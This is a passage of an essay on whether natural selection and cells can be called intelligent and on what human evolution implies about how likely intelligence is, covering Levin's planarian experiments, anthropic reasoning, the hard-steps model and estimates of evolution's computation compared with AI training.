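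A single artificial neuron gives each condition a weight and responds when the total is high enough. Computers can learn rules of this kind efficiently from examples, but Kanade adds that selection can't be relied on to learn even these if it has to succeed no matter how common each condition is.

These limits apply to evolution towards one fixed target. Valiant thinks complicated mechanisms evolved in stages, with each stage bringing the next target within reach. The digital organisms of Lenski and colleagues illustrate this. They evolved EQU, a parity rule with two inputs, only when simpler operations earned rewards. Valiant admits that parity rules look biologically unnatural, but he regards this as a prediction of his theory, since organisms should not depend on rules that selection can't find.

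So people can solve a kind of problem that selection, in this model, can solve only by first producing something like people. One such problem does not establish whether people or selection is more intelligent overall, but it is better evidence for the premise than the fact that selection has no brain.

### Cells that solve problems

Levin makes a similar case for cells. He favors William James's idea that intelligence is the ability to reach the same end by different means, and he finds many examples in growing bodies. One comes from the 1940s, when Gerhard Fankhauser studied newts with extra sets of chromosomes, which have unusually large cells. Their kidney tubules were still about the normal size because each contained fewer cells. When the cells were largest, a single cell bent around to form the wall that several would normally make.

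Levin's best-known experiments use planarians, small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. A piece cut from the middle grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. The cells on either side of a cut were neighbours before it was made, yet those on one side make a head and those on the other a tail. They must therefore respond to something about the piece as a whole. Levin thinks they do this partly through electrical signals. Body cells maintain voltages, as neurons do, and share them with their neighbours through small channels.

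In 2017 Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues soaked pieces of worm for about three days in octanol, which temporarily blocks these channels. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. When the experimenters cut these two-headed worms again in plain water, the pieces grew two heads again, although nobody had changed their DNA. The other worms looked normal, but when the experimenters cut them, about a quarter of the pieces also grew two heads. The treatment had evidently changed something in the tissue that affects what it will regrow, even in the worms that looked normal.

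Levin calls this a rewritten memory of the body's shape and compares it to changing a thermostat's setting. The comparison is good, but it also suggests that the ability might be modest, because a thermostat can reach the same temperature in summer and winter but can do little else.

Another experiment from his laboratory is closer to intelligence in the sense used here, because the situation was probably new to the worms. In 2019 Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues kept planarians in a solution of barium chloride, which interferes with the channels that let potassium out of cells. The worms' heads fell apart within days. They then grew new heads that could tolerate barium, and the activity of a fairly small number of genes had changed in these heads. Planarians are unlikely to have met much barium in the wild, so selection probably did not prepare them for it specifically. They may have had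 a general response to overexcited cells that happened to work against barium too. That would still be a useful generality, but much less impressive than working out a remedy.

Robert Chis-Ciure and Levin tried to measure such abilities in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025). Their measure is the logarithm of a ratio, the effort a blind search would need to find a solution divided by the effort the organism needs. By their estimate, an amoeba following a chemical trail is at least a hundred times as efficient as blind search, and the planarians in barium are about 10²¹ times as efficient.

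This is almost the same calculation as Dembski and Marks's active information, and it has a similar weakness. It measures how much better something does than blind search, but something can do much better without being intelligent. Dawkins's program needs about 10³⁶ times fewer attempts than chance to find its line from *Hamlet*. By this measure it would be far more intelligent than the worms, although it can do only one thing and is given the answer in advance. A measure of intelligence also has to count how many different problems something can solve.

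### No line between egg and adult

Levin has a second argument, which doesn't depend on any particular experiment. Each of us began as a single cell that seemed explainable by chemistry alone, and became a person with a mind. Development is gradual, and chemistry doesn't suddenly turn into thought at any stage. He concludes that cognition is a matter of degree and extends down to the cell.

1. An adult has some intelligence.
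2. If a developing human has some intelligence at one moment, it also had some a moment earlier.
3. Therefore the fertilised egg had some intelligence.

The argument has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap, or sorites. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Nearly all philosophers agree that this reasoning is flawed, though they disagree about where the flaw is. Similarly, a girl who grows up to be tall doesn't become tall on any particular day, but that doesn't mean she was a tall baby.

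Levin could answer that "tall" and "heap" are all-or-nothing words for things that vary by degree, whereas he is asking how much intelligence the egg has and needs only an amount above zero. But gradual growth doesn't guarantee that either, because intelligence could increase smoothly from nothing, as a train's speed does when it leaves a station.

The argument would also be hard to limit to the egg. The egg developed gradually, and the first cells presumably arose by small steps from chemicals that were not alive. If no small step can produce intelligence from none, those chemicals must have had some too. Levin finds this less absurd than most people would, and has said he doubts that the scale of intelligence has a zero. But if everything has some intelligence, having some does not distinguish an egg from anything else.

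The argument works better against people who think a mind must enter the body from outside at a particular moment, because development is gradual and any moment they choose looks arbitrary. Otherwise, how much intelligence a cell has is a question for experiments, as Levin often says.

### Competence and the word "intelligence"

Dennett's rule for such cases is that we shouldn't credit a creature with comprehension if competence alone would explain what it does. He and Levin were allies, though the rule seems to count against Levin. In a 2020 essay in *Aeon*, also called *Cognition all the way down*, they recommended treating cells as agents with goals when that helps biologists predict and control what the cells do, but they did not claim that cells understand what they are doing.

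Dennett's rule is about comprehension, so it can't establish that selection and cells are unintelligent, but it is a reason not to infer too much from a word like "remembers". When a planarian "remembers" its shape, some tissue has a lasting state that affects later growth, and we don't have to suppose that anything in the worm recalls that shape.

Some biologists have objected more strongly to claims about the minds of cells. In a 2024 paper, David Robinson and colleagues argued that there is no good evidence for the theory that all cells are conscious. They may well be right, but their objection is about consciousness, not intelligence.

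Another objection is that calling selection and cells intelligent stretches the word until it means very little. By Chen's standard, we should ask whether the wider use serves a purpose. It has served one for Levin, whose experiments began from the idea that tissues have something like goals, and for Kouvaris and colleagues, who used machine learning theory to predict when gene networks would generalise. A wide definition does no harm as long as we keep track of how much intelligence each process has. It becomes misleading if someone argues that evolution learns, that learning is intelligent, and that human intelligence therefore came from an intelligence at least as great. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first two claims could be true of a process with a tiny fraction of our abilities.

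### Comparing selection, cells and people

No single test covers all three, but we can compare them on the abilities that matter most for reaching goals.

| | Natural selection | Cells and tissues | Human adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One round of testing per generation, in many organisms at once | Seconds to weeks | Seconds to years |
| Foresight | None, though what worked before may work again | Correct errors in growth, with no sign of planning | Can accept a loss now for a gain later |
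| Generality | Any heritable trait that affects reproduction | Mostly growth, repair and chemistry | Many problems unrelated to survival |
| Use of models | Gene networks can reflect past environments | Tissues can store a pattern to regrow | Can test plans in imagination |

Selection is fastest when generations are short. The mutation with a 1 per cent advantage that took 1,400 generations to spread among snakes would need about 35,000 years in people, but only about 19 days in bacteria that divide every 20 minutes. In large populations of bacteria, selection also acts on billions of mutations at once. Bacteria often become resistant to a new antibiotic before chemists can develop another, so selection may well be better than we are at this task.

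People can plan ahead in a way that natural selection can't. A chess player can give up her queen because she has worked out that she will win five moves later. Selection can't accept a loss for the sake of a later gain, and the digital organism that went through a harmful step just before it evolved EQU did so by luck. But the difference in foresight is easy to exaggerate. As Kouvaris and colleagues point out, people can't see the future either, and they make predictions by generalising from the past.

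A gene network that reflects past environments is a model of a sort, but selection can't use it to evaluate a design before trying it. An engineer can quickly reject many bridge designs on paper, whereas selection has to test each design in a living organism, and most failures kill the organism or reduce its number of offspring.

The strongest reason to think that people are more intelligent than natural selection is their generality. Selection can adapt organisms to deserts and deep oceans, which no single person could do, but it only favours traits that help organisms leave descendants. People can pursue almost any goal, from proving a theorem to negotiating a peace treaty, even if it conflicts with reproduction. They can also use selection as a tool. For example, a chemist can breed an enzyme, though she has to make sure that the molecules she wants are the ones that get copied.

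Cells are easier to judge than natural selection. Levin himself thinks that a single cell's goals are far smaller in scale than an animal's, and a fertilised egg has a narrower range of behaviour than many other cells. Unlike a human egg, the single-celled pond creature *Stentor* can bend away from an irritant, try other responses if that fails, and finally let go and swim off. The first premise of the argument from development therefore holds.

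### How much intelligence would be too much

Even if selection has some intelligence, the argument from evolution refutes the adequacy principle unless selection is at least as intelligent as we are. Selection produced the human brain, and no engineer can build anything like it, so someone could argue that selection is that intelligent. But selection had about four billion years and a planet full of organisms. An agent that needs far more time and attempts than another to reach a goal is less able to reach it, as we would say if we were comparing two people. We also can't judge selection only by the lineages that survived, because the great majority of species that have ever lived are extinct.

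Even if that reply is wrong, Watson's theory does little to support the adequacy principle. On his account, evolution began blind and became smarter as gene networks accumulated the results of past selection. The first molecules that copied themselves had no such networks. If selection is now as intelligent as we are, it started out much less intelligent, and that would be another case of greater intelligence coming from less.

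## How much human evolution shows about the likelihood of intelligence

If natural selection produced human minds, then intelligence can come from a less intelligent process. It doesn't follow that intelligence tends to evolve wherever there is life, or that engineers should be able to build it, though people often draw both conclusions. Similarly, a lottery win shows that a ticket can win, but not that most tickets do, or that anyone could pick the winning numbers on purpose.

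### From evolution to machines

Chalmers argues that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, we can produce a machine at least as intelligent as an average person within centuries. In 2010 he thought such a machine was more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see one within three decades.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). Because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, he argued, evolution and engineers both have to build complicated things in stages, out of smaller assemblies that already work. He concluded that if nature has made something, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". He compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly, and once engineers had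 powerful enough engines, they surpassed the birds within a few decades.

But flight evolved separately in each of those groups, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, as far as we know. Knowing that something is possible also doesn't tell us how long it will take to build. Moravec thought the main obstacle was that computers were about a million times too slow, and he expected engineers to be able to close that gap in ten years. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply to another version of his argument, expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would have been enough even with a billion times the processing power.

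*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) separates two claims in Chalmers's step from evolution to engineers. The first is that producing human intelligence was not very hard for evolution, since evolution did it. The second is that if it was not very hard for evolution, it will not be extremely hard for engineers. The second claim needs some support from outside biology, such as confidence that engineers can find new methods. Someone with enough of that confidence would not need the evidence from evolution, because they would expect engineers to succeed even at something that was extremely hard for evolution.

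### What our own existence shows

The claim about evolution is vulnerable to a selection effect, since every species that wonders how often intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on its own planet. Suppose a trillion planets have life. If human-level intelligence evolves on one in ten of them, there are 100 billion intelligent species. If it evolves on one in a billion, there are 1,000. In both cases, all of these species have the same evidence about their own origin.

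A reporter who interviews only lottery winners learns nothing about the odds from the fact that an interviewee won, because she would never have met a loser. If a player who doesn't know the odds wins, she has some evidence that they are good, because she would also have been there to see herself lose. Our position differs from both. Nobody picked us from a list of planets where intelligence evolved, but if it had not evolved here, we would not have been here to see that.

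Philosophers have proposed two rules for such cases, and they give different answers.

- The self-sampling assumption says that we should reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers in our reference class, which is the group we count ourselves among, such as evolved intelligent beings.
- The self-indication assumption says that the fact that we exist is a reason to favour hypotheses on which there are more observers. People who accept it usually combine it with self-sampling.

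Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Before the people learn their room numbers, they should think heads and tails equally likely under self-sampling. Under self-indication, they should think tails 100 times more likely, because it produces 100 times as many people. Suppose one of them then learns she is in room 7. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. By self-sampling alone, she should now think heads 100 times more likely. With self-indication, the two factors of 100 cancel, and she should think heads and tails equally likely.

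We can apply both rules to the planets, starting from even odds between the two hypotheses. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every member will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, whichever hypothesis is true. Self-sampling therefore leaves the odds even. Self-indication weights each hypothesis's probability by the number of observers it predicts. If all the species are about equally numerous, the ratio of observers is 100 billion to 1,000, so common intelligence becomes 100 million times more likely than rare intelligence. Someone who started out thinking rare intelligence a million times more likely would still favour common intelligence by a hundred to one after applying this rule.

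Self-sampling leaves the two hypotheses equally likely only if there are enough planets. If only 1,000 planets had life, we would expect about 100 intelligent species on the first hypothesis, but on the second the chance of even one would be about one in a million. The existence of any intelligent species would then be strong evidence that intelligence is common.

Both rules are hard to accept. The result of self-sampling depends on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. If we counted crows and other clever animals as observers, and they lived on every planet with life, then finding ourselves on a planet with people would be evidence that human-level intelligence is common. Self-indication gives us a reason to believe almost any theory with a large enough population. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone who accepts it and gives any nonzero probability to a universe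 with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of that universe, even without astronomical evidence.

The self-indication assumption doesn't simply favour the hypothesis on which intelligence evolves most easily either, because it counts only observers whose evidence is like ours. Our planet is 4.5 billion years old, and we see no sign of other intelligent life. If intelligence arose quickly on most planets, few intelligent species would appear so late and see no sign of others.

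The astrophysicist Daniel Whitmire rejects the selection effect altogether. He is answering the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued that life on Earth tells us nothing about how easily life begins, because we were bound to observe it either way. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises Whitmire's reply, which is that when we test a theory against a known fact, we should ask how probable the fact was before it happened. In the example, the chance that intelligence would evolve on Earth was one in ten on one hypothesis and one in a billion on the other, so this reasoning also favours common intelligence by 100 million to one. But we are asking about Earth only because we live here. Whitmire's reply works only if we are like the player rather than the reporter.

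### Intelligence in other animals

Other evidence depends less on which rule is right. Bats and dolphins find their way by echolocation, which people did not need in order to evolve. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent of planets with intelligent observers or on all of them. Since it exists on Earth, the second hypothesis becomes 100 times more likely than the first, even by self-sampling alone. Intelligence that evolved outside our own line of ancestors is evidence of the same kind.

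The best example is the octopus. Its last common ancestor with people lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. It repeatedly probes the bowl, goes back to its lair and returns. Finally it wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. This is only an anecdote, but controlled experiments show that octopuses learn quickly.

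Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of her species also bend sticks, so she may have been adapting a habit more than inventing a tool. But crows do many other clever things, such as hiding food and deceiving birds that might steal it.

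Birds have small brains, but their neurons are tightly packed. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that the forebrains of some parrots and crows have as many neurons as those of monkeys with much larger brains. In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared how certain sensory circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice. The circuits do similar jobs, but their neurons form at different times and in different regions of the embryo's brain, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved them separately. Both groups started from a brain inherited from their common ancestor, though. Nikolai Hecker and colleagues reported that year that neurons that inhibit other neurons have very similar genetic switches in chickens and mammals, while those that excite other neurons vary more.

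Apes are cleverer than most animals but are weaker evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve. The ancestor we share with chimpanzees lived only about six million years ago and probably already had many of the abilities that both species have now, so those abilities probably evolved in our own line, where the selection effect applies.

Shulman gives three possible explanations for the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. The first is that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once there are nervous systems. The second is that crow-level intelligence evolves easily, but the step from there to human-level intelligence is very unlikely. The third is that these animals' worm-like common ancestor had, by great luck, a nervous system that was unusually easy to improve. This is hard to rule out because all these animals inherited neurons from that ancestor.

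People may have prevented a second species as intelligent as ours from evolving or surviving, since we have taken over the way of life it would need. The absence of such a species therefore may not mean that the last step towards human intelligence was very unlikely. Neanderthals made tools and had brains as large as ours, and they died out after our ancestors arrived in Europe, though researchers disagree about whether our ancestors caused this.

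### The hard-steps model

Carter thought the time human evolution took was evidence that intelligence is rare. People appeared about 4 billion years after life became possible on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet unfit for complex life in about another billion. Evolution therefore used roughly four-fifths of the time available. Carter found this puzzling because the time evolution takes and the lifetime of a star depend on different processes and could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand.

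Brandon Carter compared how long intelligence takes to evolve on average with how long a planet stays habitable. If intelligence usually takes far less time, we should have appeared much earlier. If it takes about the same time, that would be a strange coincidence. He preferred the remaining possibility, that it usually takes far longer. Most planets then run out of time, and any observers must live on one of the lucky few where intelligence evolved sooner.

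Suppose that intelligence requires *n* steps in a fixed order, each of which takes much longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The few planets that complete them all would tend to do so late, because the chance of finishing by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. With four steps, doubling the time makes success 2⁴ = 16 times as likely, so only one successful planet in 16 succeeds in the first half of its habitable period. If that period is *L*, the average time left after success is *L*/(*n* + 1). Earth has about 5.2 billion habitable years in all and about one billion left, which suggests four steps. Carter originally estimated only one or two, because he thought life on Earth had another five billion years.

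The timing doesn't show how hard the steps are. The economist Robin Hanson compares them to locks that a person has an hour to pick. One lock might normally take ten hours and another a million years. But if we hear only from people who opened every lock within the hour, both locks will have taken them about the same time on average.

The model does limit how many hard steps can have happened recently. If there were four and the last of them produced human intelligence, the other three could have happened at almost any time in the preceding 4 billion years. The chance that any of them happened in the last 6 million years, after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, is less than one in 200. So even if intelligence is very rare, our ancestors are unlikely to have needed a long series of improbable accidents after that separation to become human.

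Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, estimated how hard the steps are. One version of their model has three steps: the origin of life, the origin of complex cells like ours, and intelligence. They had no idea how long each step takes on average, so they gave equal probability to every order of magnitude from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years. They then updated these probabilities using the dates in the fossil record, correcting for the selection effect.

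Before using the dates, they gave a 27 per cent probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence. Afterwards, they lowered that probability to 0.2 per cent and gave a 94 per cent probability that the chance is less than one in a trillion.

Much of this pessimism comes from the range Snyder-Beattie and colleagues started with, which already implied a 49 per cent probability that the chance of intelligence evolving was below one in a trillion. The dates are evidence against very fast steps, but they fit slow and extremely slow steps about equally well, so the result depends on how slow the steps are allowed to be, as the researchers acknowledge. They would have had to assume that no step takes more than 40 billion years on average to get even a 10 per cent probability that the chance was better than one in ten, and they think we know too little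 to assume that. They also say that self-indication would reverse their conclusion, and that finding a second, independent origin of life would show that life's origin is not extremely rare.

### Waiting for oxygen

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; final version 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues reply that geologists can readily suggest reasons. For about the first half of Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen. Oxygen stabilised near its present level only about 400 million years ago. The highest-altitude permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53 per cent of the present level, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. Earth has therefore been reliably suitable for people for only about the last 9 per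 cent of its history, and we did not arrive especially late in that period.

Supporters of hard steps also point out that each of the proposed steps seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues answer that a step can look unique without being improbable, because the other cases may have died out, or the first success may have prevented a second. For example, an ancestor of plants and algae took in bacteria more than a billion years ago, and those bacteria became the parts of the cell that capture sunlight. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago, though biologists had long treated the earlier event as unique. We know of only three species of *Paulinella* that do this. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

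Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative explains our late arrival by the slow rise of oxygen, but that rise also took a large part of Earth's habitable lifetime. If oxygen was unlikely to rise in time, there was still a hard step, but a geological one instead of a biological one. They cite models in which oxygen was bound to rise eventually once living things began producing it, but nobody knows how typical Earth is in this respect.

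Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of their model in which land vertebrates and then intelligence had to wait for oxygen. In that version, the dates fitted faster steps much better, but more than 60 per cent of the probability remained on chances below one in a trillion. So if Mills and colleagues are right, the timing of human evolution is no longer good evidence that intelligence is rare, but it isn't evidence that it's common either.

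We also have no sign of intelligence beyond Earth. Even slow spacecraft could cross our galaxy in about 100 million years, roughly 1% of the galaxy's age, so if intelligent species were common, we might expect one to have reached us. But such species may not have wanted to travel or may not have lasted long enough, and astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky for signals.

### The cost of repeating evolution

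Even if intelligence evolves easily given a planet and a few billion years, engineers don't have that much space or time. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation evolution had used. She reckoned that, at a typical time since neurons evolved, all the nervous systems alive together performed the equivalent of about 10²⁵ operations a second. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, that makes about 10⁴¹ operations. She used this as one of several guides to how much computation it would take to build a machine as capable as people, and gave it only about a tenth of the weight.

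Cotra's total is very uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom had earlier estimated that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at one time, about a tenth of them in insects. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second, so simulating them all for a billion years would take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations, or 3,000 times Cotra's total. A detailed simulation could take ten million times more.

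Counting only nervous systems may also underestimate the computation needed. Animals evolved in a real environment, with real food and weather, and a programmer would have to simulate some of that. The selection effect could raise the estimate further. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a billion, a programmer would need to simulate about a billion planets' histories, on average, to produce it once. At Cotra's figure for each history, that would take 10⁵⁰ operations.

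Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that such estimates are almost useless for predicting when machines will match people, because brains and computers use computation so differently. A designer who understands a problem may need a tiny fraction of the computation that a blind search would.

Moravec and Chalmers can reply that engineers don't have to repeat the search. They can use electricity instead of reinventing the chemistry by which cells get their energy. Natural selection also didn't specifically favour intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as defences against parasites. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, set problems that gradually become harder, and stop producing mutations that always kill. Shulman and Bostrom think these shortcuts would greatly reduce the computation needed, but can't say whether by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

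Machines have since become capable of a great deal with far less computation than repeating evolution would take. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Cotra's figure for evolution is about five thousand trillion times larger. Later systems have used more operations than GPT-4, but still far fewer than 10⁴¹. People can now test what machines can do instead of inferring it from what evolution did.

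But these systems learned largely from text people had written, using methods people had designed. Evolution had neither kind of help, so the systems' success doesn't show how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence, or on how many other planets it has done so.
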